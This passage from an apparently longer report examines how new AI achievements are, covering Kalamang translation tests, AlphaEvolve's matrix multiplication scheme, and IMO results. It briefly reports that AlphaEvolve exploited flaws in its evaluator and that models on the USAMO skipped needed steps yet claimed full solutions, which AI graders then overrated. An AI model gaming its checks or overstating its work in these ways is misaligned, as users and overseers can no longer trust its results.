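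Aycock and colleagues attributed the 3.6-point gain to the whole book containing more of the test's words than its parallel part does. They found that the share of those words that appeared in a prompt predicted the prompt's score well. No prompt departed significantly from this trend, so they concluded that the explanations gave no significant advantage. This is plausible, but a test on 100 sentences could easily miss a modest benefit. In their own later Kalamang tests, Shaw and colleagues put the standard deviation of their better scores at about 3 points.

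The pattern also held for two languages that Gemini already knew to some extent. Its translations into Guarani scored 26.6 with no material, 25.8 with the parallel part of a grammar, and 22.2 with the whole grammar, so the book made them worse. The three scores for translations into Nepali were within 0.1 of each other.

### What Gemini learned from its prompt

Aycock and colleagues accepted that Gemini had translated a language it had not seen in training, but disputed that it had learned from grammatical description. A student who learns that way can read that objects take the ending *at* and then add it to a noun that no example covers. The table supports them on both points. Gemini produced almost nothing useful without the material and much better translations with it. But it translated into Kalamang better with a prompt of about 800 words, made up of similar examples for each word in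 the sentence, than with the whole book of nearly 100,000 words.

This suggests that Gemini mostly found supplied sentences resembling the one it had to translate and fitted other supplied words into them. The test sentences were new, so it was not retrieving finished translations. Recombining supplied material is a weaker achievement than learning a language from a description of its rules, but the previous year's models had done it less well.

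Aycock and colleagues also tested NLLB, a small model that Meta built only for translation. They fine-tuned it on the book's parallel sentences, without the explanations, which took an hour on a single graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini's 34.4 with the whole book. When translating into English, it scored 28.6, well below Gemini's 34.4. Parallel sentences were therefore enough to roughly match Gemini's score in one direction, though similar scores don't prove that the two models worked in the same way.

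Grammatical information helped with tasks about grammar. Aycock and colleagues replaced the book's explanations with a profile of Kalamang that was almost as long, drawn from a database that records features of the world's languages, such as word order, in a standard format. In one task, Gemini had to tell real Kalamang sentences from copies with the words out of order. It scored up to 3 percentage points higher with the profile and the parallel part than with the parallel part alone, and up to 8 points higher than with the whole book.

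In the other task, Gemini wrote the glosses itself. It labelled 46.1% of word parts correctly with the profile and the parallel part, 45.4% with the parallel part alone, 40.1% with the whole book, and 21.0% with the explanations alone. The gloss test contained only 447 words, so the profile's lead of 0.7 points amounts to only a few labels. The poor results for the whole book are more informative, and suggest that the format was part of the problem and that Gemini could make some use of grammar presented as a list of facts.

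### Newer models and other languages

Gemini 1.5 Flash was not the strongest model even in 2024, but OpenAI's stronger GPT-4.1 also relied on examples when Shaw and colleagues tested it on Kalamang in 2025. Its chrF score for translation into Kalamang was 17.4 with no material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. The gain from adding the grammar to the parallel sentences was well within the margin of error. Shaw and colleagues also cite Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024), who tested GPT-4 Turbo on sixteen languages. In all but three cases, it did better with only the dictionary and parallel sentences than when it was also given the full grammar.

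Shaw and colleagues then tested Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers, mainly in Nigeria, but little presence online. They scanned a previously undigitized 1981 grammar, had native speakers translate new test sentences, and asked a linguist with no real knowledge of Kanuri to do the same task as the model. On one set of sentences, GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 when given a dictionary and parallel sentences, and 17.7 when given a dictionary and the whole grammar. The linguist scored 19.3. These scores are far below those for Kalamang. The test sentences were longer and closer to ordinary speech and writing than the examples in a grammar, which each illustrate one point.

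Native speakers compared these attempts with translations by other native speakers. On a scale where 100 means the judges had no preference, with parallel sentences GPT-4.1 scored 15 for fluency and the linguist scored 12. Some of the model's errors were drastic. A Kanuri speaker translated its version of advice to stay away from a person shouting in public back into English as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

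The model did about as well as a person with the same books, which supports part of Google's comparison with a human learner. But both did badly, so matching a beginner is a low standard. The linguist's result also offers another explanation for Aycock and colleagues' finding. The book may be a poor guide to translation, since even someone trained to read grammars did not clearly do better with it than the model. One linguist and 102 sentences are thin evidence, but Aycock and colleagues also note that Visser wrote her grammar to describe Kalamang rather than to teach it.

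In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues asked whether models can get better at using such material in general. They trained small models to translate several other languages from supplied dictionary entries, parallel sentences and grammar passages, using chrF as the reward, and then tested them on Kalamang. With the same material in the prompt, the open model Qwen3-4B scored 25.6 into Kalamang before this training and 34.6 after it. Conventional fine-tuning on reference translations reached only 28.6. Since this training included no Kalamang, the model had apparently learned something general about using a dictionary and examples.

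Šnajdr and colleagues also trained versions of the model that each lacked one kind of material. Scores for translation into Kalamang fell by 8.4 points without the dictionary, 7.3 without the parallel sentences, and 1.5 without the grammar. However, each prompt contained only two passages from the grammar, which a program had picked because their wording overlapped with the sentence to be translated. A passage that explains the relevant rule may share few words with that sentence, so the experiment probably underestimates how much well-chosen explanations could help.

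### Rules in invented languages

Grammatical explanations are hard to test fairly with real languages, because a model may already know something about the language and any natural grammar book mixes rules with examples. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) avoids both problems by enciphering French and Latin. The cipher replaces each letter with another letter or a pair of letters, so the words become unrecognizable but the endings still follow regular patterns. Each of the 1,400 basic test items has its own key, so each is in effect a small new language.

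Every prompt included the dictionary entries the model needed. Some prompts also included the relevant explanations from a grammar, and others added only the translated examples from the same passage. Many of the test words appeared nowhere in the grammar, so the model could not copy the right form and had to work out which rule applied. In one of the easier items the model had to give the plural of a noun, and in a harder one it had to translate "the crosses that we chose", where the French verb form has to agree with "crosses".

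Marmonier and colleagues found that models could learn from explanations to a measurable extent, but less so as the grammar became more complicated. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on worked solutions based on coded French improved it considerably, but the gains carried over poorly to the coded Latin and to more complex rules. So Aycock and colleagues' result on Kalamang doesn't mean that language models can't apply a rule they have read. This experiment gave the models a few short, relevant rules, whereas a 500-page book mixes such rules with much else. One weakness of the experiment is that the code disguises French words but keeps most of French grammar, which these models know well, so some of that knowledge may have helped.

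The ability also seems to vary widely between models. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported on a study in which Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes tested models on tasks that included working out the rules of a made-up language. Most of the models could not find linguistic rules the way people can, but one analysed language much as a graduate student would.

### Whether Kalamang is still unseen

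Google's argument from obscurity was reasonable in 2024 but has since weakened. Visser's grammar is free online under an open licence, as Šnajdr and colleagues note, and so is her dictionary. Aycock and colleagues counted more than 3,000 parallel sentences across the published sources. Papers that use the benchmark also spread pieces of it, and *SIEVE* (2026) omits sample questions to avoid leaking them. The web crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended years after the grammar and dictionary appeared.

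The best available check for whether a model saw Kalamang in training is to ask it for translations with no reference material in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.0 on chrF++ when translating into Kalamang this way, and GPT-4.1 scored 16.1 a year later. GPT-4.1 may have seen a little Kalamang or may only have guessed better, but neither model could translate the language. Qwen3-4B turned a sentence about Rustam wanting to bathe but feeling cold into "Rustam sees and hears the sound", so it had recognized the name and invented the rest. These results are weak evidence about the much larger models of late 2026, which need the same test before anyone calls Kalamang new to them. Even a low score would not prove that Kalamang was absent from the training data, since a model that had read the grammar might be unable to use it without a cue in the prompt.

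A model may also know some of a language's words without having seen the language. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 21 existing constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon. When translating into English, the open models averaged 35.2 on chrF++ for languages that borrow their vocabulary from natural ones and 14.5 for languages with invented vocabularies. Kalamang's speakers live in Indonesia, so their language may well contain Indonesian words that a model would recognize. But GPT-4.1 and the earlier models scored low when given no material on Kalamang, which suggests that such words helped them little.

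Contamination would undermine only part of the original claim. If a 2026 model translated Kalamang well, that alone would not show that it had learned the language from its prompt. But GPT-4.1's chrF score rose from 17.4 to 58.2 when it received the grammar and parallel sentences. Its training was the same in both runs, so the increase depended on the added material.

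## Algorithms found by FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has applied language models to mathematical problems where a system could beat the best published answer, whereas in the Kalamang tests the researchers already had the correct translations. Its FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) both set such records. A computer can check each record exactly, so critics have rarely questioned whether the results are correct. They have asked whether someone else achieved them first and whether a simpler search would have done as well. The main dispute concerns AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices.

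### The search loop

Both systems use evolutionary program search. The model doesn't have to state the answer itself. It writes programs that build the answer or look for it, and the loop runs like this:

1. A person writes a seed program, often a naive one, and an evaluator, which serves as the verifier. AlphaEvolve also takes a description of the problem in ordinary language.
2. The software picks some of the better programs found so far and copies them into a prompt.
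3. The language model reads them and proposes a change to the code.
4. The software runs the changed program, and the evaluator scores the result.
5. If the program works and scores well enough, the software adds it to the collection and goes back to the second step.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) compare this to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations. The search can get stuck if the descendants of a single good program take over the collection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions techniques that prevent this by preserving variety. One is to run several separate populations, known as islands. Another selects programs partly by traits such as length, so that an unusual program can survive with a mediocre score.

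The model does not change during a run, so it can draw only on its training and the prompt, which includes earlier programs. People also contribute a good deal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

### FunSearch and cap sets

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described FunSearch in *Nature* in December 2023. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which can be explained with the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values, so the deck has 3⁴ = 81 cards. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards with no such trio, and with four features the largest has 20 cards. With eight features there are 6,561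 possible cards, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be. The largest known had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

The researchers wrote most of the program. It gives every card a priority, goes through the cards from highest to lowest, and keeps each one that doesn't complete a "set" with two cards it has already kept. The language model rewrote only the function that assigns the priorities, and each version's score was the number of cards kept. Since nobody had published a 512-card example, verbatim copying is very unlikely. But adding items greedily in order of priority is a standard method, and FunSearch's contribution was a better order.

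The programs were short enough for people to read and learn from. The researchers noticed a symmetry in one that FunSearch had written for a related problem, and they got better results by restricting later searches to symmetrical solutions. These results helped with the wider question of how fast the maximum grows as features are added. The maximum grows roughly as a constant raised to the power of the number of features, and FunSearch raised the proven lower limit for that constant from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The proven upper limit is about 2.756. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) says that FunSearch solved the cap set problem. This overstates the result, because the gap between the two limits is almost as wide as before.

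### AlphaEvolve's matches and improvements

DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It used more capable language models than FunSearch, from Google's Gemini family, and could rewrite programs of hundreds of lines rather than one short function at a time. DeepMind tried it on more than fifty mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. In eleven dimensions, for example, the largest known number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size went from 592 to 593.

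The matches are weak evidence of novelty, because the best known constructions may have been in the model's training data. The improvements are stronger evidence. DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication for 54 combinations of matrix sizes. It matched the smallest known number of multiplications in 38, beat it in 14 and needed more in two. For a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix, it reduced the number from 66 to 63.

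Georgiev and colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several. It sometimes also generalized solutions for particular sizes into a formula for every size. For one problem, on Kakeya sets in finite fields, AlphaEvolve found a construction, Google's Deep Think model proved that it worked, and AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, wrote the proof in Lean. AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in the evaluator, for instance when the evaluator only approximated a condition that a solution had to meet, so high scores need a separate exact check. Because the study covers a stated list of problems, it is less prone than most announcements to the reporting bias that Tao, a coauthor, has criticized.

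At least one of AlphaEvolve's records lasted less than a month. The problem was how much the distinct differences between numbers in two sets of whole numbers can outnumber the distinct sums. In May 2025, AlphaEvolve used a set of 54,265 numbers to raise the best known value of an exponent that measures this from 1.14465 to 1.1584. Later that month, Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.173050 by explicitly constructing a vastly larger set. His gain was about as large as AlphaEvolve's, so the record AlphaEvolve beat was evidently not close to the limit of what people could do.

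Other researchers soon built similar systems with openly available models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that one such system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison used DeepMind's reported figures and did not equalize computing budgets. Newer models used in such replications may also have trained on the solutions that DeepMind published, a concern that did not apply to AlphaEvolve.

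### From 49 multiplications to 48

A matrix is a grid of numbers. If one 2×2 matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and another has rows (e, f) and (g, h), their product has four entries: ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh. Computing these directly takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use only seven, by multiplying sums and differences of entries and reusing the results. For example, he obtained af + bh by adding a(f − h) and (a + b)h, because the two copies of ah cancel. Each of these two products is also used to compute another entry.

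Strassen's method saves more multiplications on larger matrices because the letters can stand for blocks of numbers instead of single numbers. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices with seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven multiplications of single numbers, for a total of 49. The direct method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48. DeepMind presented it as the first improvement on Strassen's 1969 method for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers that can include the square root of −1).

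A saving of one multiplication in 49 also compounds. A program can multiply two 1,024×1,024 matrices by splitting each into a 4×4 grid of blocks, then splitting those blocks in the same way, for five levels in total. Strassen's method then needs 49⁵ multiplications, about 282 million, while AlphaEvolve's needs 48⁵, about 255 million, which is roughly 10% fewer. The direct method needs 64⁵, more than a billion.

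A 4×4 scheme with r multiplications can multiply n×n matrices using about n^(log₄ r) multiplications. The exponent is about 2.807 for r = 49 and 2.792 for r = 48. Both are higher than the best proven exponent, which *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) gives as about 2.3713, although the methods behind such figures are useful only for astronomically large matrices. Among methods for small matrices, an algorithm by A. V. Smirnov, cited in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (Rosowski, 2020), also has a lower exponent, about 2.774. It multiplies a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's advance was therefore specific to the 4×4 format.

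### Waksman's 46 multiplications

Critics replied that mathematicians had known since 1970 how to multiply 4×4 matrices with only 46 multiplications. The idea goes back to a trick that Shmuel Winograd published in 1967. Each entry of a product is a sum of terms such as a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, where the a's come from the first matrix and the b's from the second. Winograd's trick rewrites it:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

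If the a's are 2 and 3 and the b's are 5 and 7, the left side is 10 + 21 = 31, and the right side is 9 × 8 − 6 − 35 = 31. The right side has three multiplications instead of two, but two of the three can be reused. The product a₁a₂ involves only the first matrix, so it can be reused along a whole row of the answer. Similarly, b₁b₂ can be reused down a whole column.

For two 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries needs two of the main products, which makes 32 multiplications. The reusable products add two for each of the four rows and two for each of the four columns, or 16 more. The total is 48, the same as AlphaEvolve's. Abraham Waksman's 1970 version saves another two. Rosowski gives a formula for an l×n matrix times an n×m matrix when n is even:

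n(lm + l + m − 1)/2

When all three sizes are 4, this gives 4 × (16 + 4 + 4 − 1)/2 = 46 multiplications. Waksman's method uses the same number but sometimes divides by 2, which Rosowski's avoids.

The weakness of these methods is that they require the entries to commute, meaning that their order in a multiplication doesn't matter. Multiplying out (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) gives the term b₂a₂, while the answer needs a₂b₂. The two are equal for ordinary or complex numbers, but generally not for matrices. For example, suppose one 2×2 matrix has a 1 in the top right corner, another has a 1 in the bottom left, and all their other entries are zero. Their product has a 1 in the top left or the bottom right, depending on the order in which they are multiplied.

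So Winograd's trick fails when the entries are blocks, and neither Waksman's method nor Rosowski's formula can be applied recursively. If they could, the exponent would be log₄ 46, about 2.762, well below AlphaEvolve's. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's never swap the order of a multiplication, so they work on blocks as well as on numbers. Wood (2025), in *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs*, calls this property crucial for recursion.

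The objection is right about a single pair of 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. Complex numbers commute, so 46 multiplications are enough, and any claim that 48 is a record for that task is wrong. The objection is wrong about the problem that Strassen's method addresses, which is to find a 4×4 scheme that also works on blocks. A program could combine the two kinds of method by applying AlphaEvolve's scheme until the blocks are 4×4 matrices of numbers, then finishing with Waksman's. This would save about 4% of the multiplications but leave the exponent unchanged.

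Rosowski also showed that some methods that mix the two matrices in a similar way can be applied recursively, if they swap rows with columns at the right moments. But these methods need more multiplications: 58 for 4×4 matrices, by his formula. For the 14×14 case, he reports an exponent of about 2.8125, slightly worse than Strassen's.

### Removing the complex numbers

AlphaEvolve's scheme used complex numbers even when the matrices contained only real numbers. Complex arithmetic takes more computation, which limited the scheme's practical value. In June 2025, about a month after DeepMind's announcement, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic produced a version that uses only fractions. They describe it in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2026).

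They transformed the existing 48-multiplication scheme instead of searching for a new one from scratch. To multiply matrices A and B, the method uses three fixed invertible matrices U, V and W, and replaces A with U⁻¹AV and B with V⁻¹BW. The product of these is U⁻¹ABW, because V and V⁻¹ cancel, and AB is easy to recover from it. The new scheme still uses 48 multiplications but has different coefficients, and a suitable choice of U, V and W removes all the complex numbers. The result works wherever it is possible to divide by 2. Dumas and colleagues did the same for AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication scheme for 3×4 and 4×7 matrices.

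Moran and colleagues describe the search for these matrices as a clever use of the schemes' symmetries combined with educated guesses. Instead of guessing, their own method determines whether a scheme with complex numbers can be converted in this way and, if so, constructs the converted version by solving systems of equations. They also proved that no such change can turn AlphaEvolve's schemes into ones that use only whole numbers.

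People have also had to reduce the number of operations the scheme needs. The first version without complex numbers used 315 operations, such as additions, besides its 48 multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to 204. Multiplying large matrices then takes about 7.375 × n^2.7925 operations in total, against about 5.727 × n^2.8074 for the best comparable version of Strassen's method. By these formulas, AlphaEvolve's scheme needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about 24 million rows. Variants that first convert the matrices to another form reduce the constants to about 5.67 for AlphaEvolve's scheme and 5 for Strassen's method. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives another version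 of the 48-multiplication scheme that reduces rounding errors.

### Kaporin's earlier scheme

Igor Kaporin's scheme for 4×4 complex matrices is closer prior art than Waksman's method. Published in November 2024, six months before DeepMind's announcement, it also uses 48 multiplications and does not require the entries to commute. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge it in a footnote as "a previous similar result". So AlphaEvolve was not the first to reach 48 over the complex numbers, and DeepMind was wrong to present Strassen's 49 as the previous best for them.

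However, AlphaEvolve's scheme is not a version of Kaporin's. Moran and colleagues proved that no change of the matrices U, V and W can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's scheme, but Dumas and colleagues removed them from AlphaEvolve's by such a change. This is unusually strong evidence against copying, because it doesn't depend on knowing what was in Gemini's training data. AlphaEvolve's scheme is also an achievement of its own, because it led to a scheme for ordinary numbers, which Kaporin's could not have done by the same route.

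The general approach predates both. A scheme with 48 multiplications has 3 × 48 × 16 = 2,304 coefficients, which specify what to add before and after each multiplication. The scheme is correct exactly when these coefficients satisfy 4,096 equations, called Brent's equations after the computer scientist Richard Brent. *Symmetries of matrix multiplication algorithms. I* (2015) describes a common way to solve them. A program adjusts the coefficients step by step to minimize a function that measures how far they are from a solution. Kaporin used a method of this type.

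AlphaEvolve's seed program for matrix multiplication was already a numerical search of this kind. The model rewrote parts of it, such as how the program chose starting values and how it pushed coefficients towards whole or half numbers, and the improved program then found the scheme. In the terms used earlier for degrees of novelty, the scheme was new, but the way of finding it looks like a recombination of known techniques. Nobody disputes that the scheme works, because a computer can check all 4,096 equations exactly.

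### Searches without a language model

A smaller dispute of this kind had followed DeepMind's AlphaDev in June 2023. AlphaDev used reinforcement learning, without a language model, to write short routines for sorting a few items, and it cut one instruction from a routine for sorting three items. Within days, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos reported that GPT-4 had removed the same instruction when he prompted it with the original code. The improvement was useful, but finding it apparently did not require DeepMind's elaborate search.

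The main competing method to AlphaEvolve for matrix multiplication is the flip graph method, which Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer introduced in 2023 and which uses no language model or learning. Suppose a scheme computes the products ab₁ and ab₂, adding the first to an entry C₁ of the answer and the second to an entry C₂. It could instead compute a(b₁ + b₂) and ab₂, add the first to C₁, and then subtract the second from C₁ as well as adding it to C₂. This change, called a flip, leaves the answer and the number of multiplications the same. A computer makes random flips, millions if necessary, until two products can be merged into one. It then continues from the new scheme, which has one fewer multiplication.

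In the 5×5 case, the result of such a search depended heavily on its starting point. Working in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, Kauers and Moosbauer could not get below 97 multiplications when they started from the standard method. They reached 95 when they started from a 96-multiplication scheme found by AlphaTensor, DeepMind's 2022 reinforcement learning system. Arai and colleagues then reached 94 without AlphaTensor's scheme, by starting with 2×2 matrices and enlarging the scheme in stages. According to Wood, their improved search could reproduce Kauers and Moosbauer's earlier results in under an hour on a laptop. Moosbauer and Poole later reached 93 by using symmetries, a number that AlphaEvolve matched but did not beat.

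In *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, Kauers and Wood (2025) improved the best known results for about thirty matrix formats. They linked the searches for different formats, so that a good scheme for one could be the starting point for another. Searches that started from the standard method for 2×2 matrices beat the previous best by one multiplication in each of three formats, including 2×5 times 5×7. Starting from a scheme with more multiplications sometimes gave a better result. For 3×4 times 4×6 matrices, schemes that began with 58 multiplications were reduced to 56, while others that began with 60 were reduced to 54.

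Kauers and Wood also started flip-graph searches from AlphaEvolve's schemes and found further improvements nearby. The flip-graph records show that progress on matrix multiplication in general doesn't require a language model, but they don't show that a flip-graph search would have found every scheme that AlphaEvolve did.

Flip-graph searches normally use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. This makes each step simple but rules out any scheme that divides by 2, such as AlphaEvolve's 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications. AlphaTensor had found a 4×4 scheme with only 47 multiplications in that arithmetic, but it does not work for ordinary numbers. Kauers and Wood could search around only nine of the thirteen new AlphaEvolve schemes they counted, because the other four involve halves. They therefore wrote versions of the search for two other kinds of arithmetic in which dividing by 2 is possible. These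 searches matched the best known number of multiplications for some matrix formats but did not improve on it for any.

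## New olympiad problems

A proof written in ordinary sentences needs a grader, unlike a scheme for multiplying matrices, which a computer can check. Since 2024, AI companies have tested their systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students that requires written proofs. Disputes about the results concern the grading, the contest conditions, and how new the problems were.

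### How clean a fresh paper is

The IMO has six problems, each worth seven points, and contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days. A jury chooses the problems from countries' proposals and avoids any that its members recognize. The problems stay secret until the exam, so a model that finished training earlier can't have seen them. A lucky guess earns little because the points are for the proof. Drawing on experience as a grader, vEnhance (2025) explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the organizers agree before the exam how many points each kind of partial progress will earn.

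Testing a model on a newly released contest ensures that it has not trained on that contest's paper, but it may have trained on similar older problems. The IMO always draws on algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and contestants spend years practising standard techniques on past problems. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models this way, therefore goes too far in describing the approach as "eliminating contamination".

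Developers train models in the same way. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA prepared its Nemotron model for the 2026 contest. NVIDIA fine-tuned one version on 414,890 examples of proofs, revisions and criticism. AI models had written these examples for 15,818 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website where people discuss contest mathematics.

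Some contest problems also have near duplicates online. In February 2025, Dimitris Papailiopoulos was surprised by how well small models did on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a short-answer contest, so he searched for its questions. The first asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, those numerals represent b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when b + 7 divides 9b + 7.

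But this was the easiest question on the exam, so a model could well have solved it without seeing the Quora page. The match is also weak evidence about the IMO, whose problems are much harder and go through stricter selection.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

Google DeepMind's first strong IMO result, in July 2024, came from two specialized systems. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, so a computer checks every step. According to Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, its developers translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and used them to train it by reinforcement learning. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Its predecessor combined a language model with a program that makes logical deductions. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that this earlier system solved 25 of 30 past IMO geometry problems.

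The two systems solved four of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 students solved. They scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. Both problems they missed were in combinatorics.

The main reply was that DeepMind had not kept to the contest's conditions. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A translation spares the system from interpreting the question, though it doesn't contain the solution. Some of the extra time was due to Lean. The mathematician Sang-il Oum told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof has to prove from scratch any theorem that isn't already in Lean's library, whereas a student can cite it.

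While working on a test problem, AlphaProof generated millions of variants and learned from trying to solve them, so it trained on near duplicates of its own test. But this is closer to a student trying simpler cases than to contamination, because AlphaProof made the variants after receiving the problem and wasn't given the answers. Lean only checked whether each attempted proof was valid.

### Low scores on the USAMO

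General-purpose models that wrote proofs in ordinary language did much worse in early 2025. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested eleven of the best reasoning models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) of March 2025, which has the same format as the IMO. Human judges gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 25% of the points and every other model less than 5%. Some of these models had done very well on the AIME, which requires only numerical answers.

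The models skipped steps that needed justification, and sometimes checked a few small cases and treated the pattern as proven. They usually claimed to have solved the problem. When the researchers had models grade the proofs, the scores were up to twenty times too high.

One explanation is that the models had relied on familiar patterns to succeed on short-answer contests; another is that developers had trained them to produce correct final answers and had rarely rewarded complete proofs. The rapid improvement that followed favours the second, although both could be true. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists a score of 36 out of 42 for M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, on the following year's exam. However, AI judges graded those proofs, using marking schemes written by people.

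### Thirty-five points at IMO 2025

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points. Both worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The Express Tribune reports that 67 of the 630 students reached the gold-medal standard. The programmer Simon Willison considered the result much more impressive than the 2024 result, because a single model had achieved it in the allotted time and nobody had translated the problems.

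The companies used different graders. As Liu notes, former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that IMO coordinators, the contest's own graders, had "officially graded and certified" its proofs by the criteria they used for students. It also quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score.

A volunteer grader objected the next day in a blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), calling any claim of official grading a misrepresentation "at best". The grader argued that consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from using a process that all the officials have endorsed. Dolinar's statement is good evidence that the IMO approved DeepMind's score, though it doesn't describe the grading process. The dispute matters less to whether the models solved the problems, because both companies published their proofs and other mathematicians could check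 them.

### A problem the models solved

Problem 1 of the 2025 paper uses a triangle of points with n points along each side, where n is at least 3. Every point must lie on at least one of n different lines. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find every possible number of sunny lines for each n.

The solution in *20260206 notes on imo 2025* (2026), a personal blog post, uses induction, which reduces each case to a smaller one. The triangle's boundary contains 3n − 3 points. A line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. When n is above 3, 2n is less than 3n − 3, so at least one line must run along a side.

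That line isn't sunny. Removing it and the points on that side leaves a triangle with n − 1 points per side, n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3, which has six points and three lines. It is easy to check by hand that zero, one or three of those lines can be sunny, but not two, so the possible numbers of sunny lines for every n are 0, 1 and 3.

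Induction is one of the first techniques olympiad students learn, and counting points on a boundary is also common. On the scale of novelty used earlier, solving Problem 1 is applying a known technique to a new problem. The model still had to identify the boundary points as the right thing to count, but it didn't need a new proof technique.

### The problem both models missed

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover all but one square in every row and every column of a 2,025 × 2,025 grid. The tiles can be any size but cannot overlap.

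The obvious choice is to leave a diagonal uncovered. The staircase-shaped areas on either side then need 2,024 tiles each, which makes 4,048. But this is far from the minimum. Even in a 4 × 4 grid, where the diagonal needs six tiles, five are enough. In this arrangement each letter is a tile and each dot is an uncovered square:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

A larger version of this pinwheel pattern works for 2,025, which is 45 × 45, and needs only 2,112 tiles.

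It is harder to prove that fewer tiles won't suffice. Let a be the length of the longest rising sequence of uncovered squares, read from left to right, and b the length of the longest falling one. The proof works by marking certain squares so that no tile can cover two of them. When the two sequences share a square, counting the marks shows that at least 2,025 + a + b − 3 tiles are needed. The case where they don't share a square takes a little more care.

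A theorem that Paul Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935 then completes the proof. Each uncovered square is labeled with the lengths of the longest rising and longest falling sequences that end there. No two squares can have the same pair of labels, because the one further right always extends a sequence ending at the other. If the greatest rising and falling lengths are a and b, there are at most a × b pairs, so a × b must be at least 2,025. The sum a + b is therefore at least 90, which gives 2,025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112.

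The theorem is standard olympiad material, so the two systems probably didn't fail for lack of it. They needed to reject the diagonal pattern, find a better one, and connect the number of tiles to rising and falling sequences. Checking the smallest cases would have misled them, because the diagonal is the best choice for 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 grids. The solution combines a known theorem with a new counting argument.

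Soon after the contest, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued that the results revealed little about AI's mathematical ability, because the five solved problems were fairly easy by IMO standards and the sixth was very hard. Willison notes that only six of the 630 students fully solved Problem 6. Burnham's argument is a fair reason not to treat the 35 points as strong evidence of creativity. However, most IMO contestants, who are among the best young mathematicians in their countries, could not solve all five of the other problems, and knowing which techniques exist had not been enough for the models tested on the USAMO four months earlier. Missing Problem 6 also doesn't show that AI fails whenever students struggle, since AlphaProof had solved a problem in 2024 that even fewer students managed.

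### Contest conditions and the scaffold

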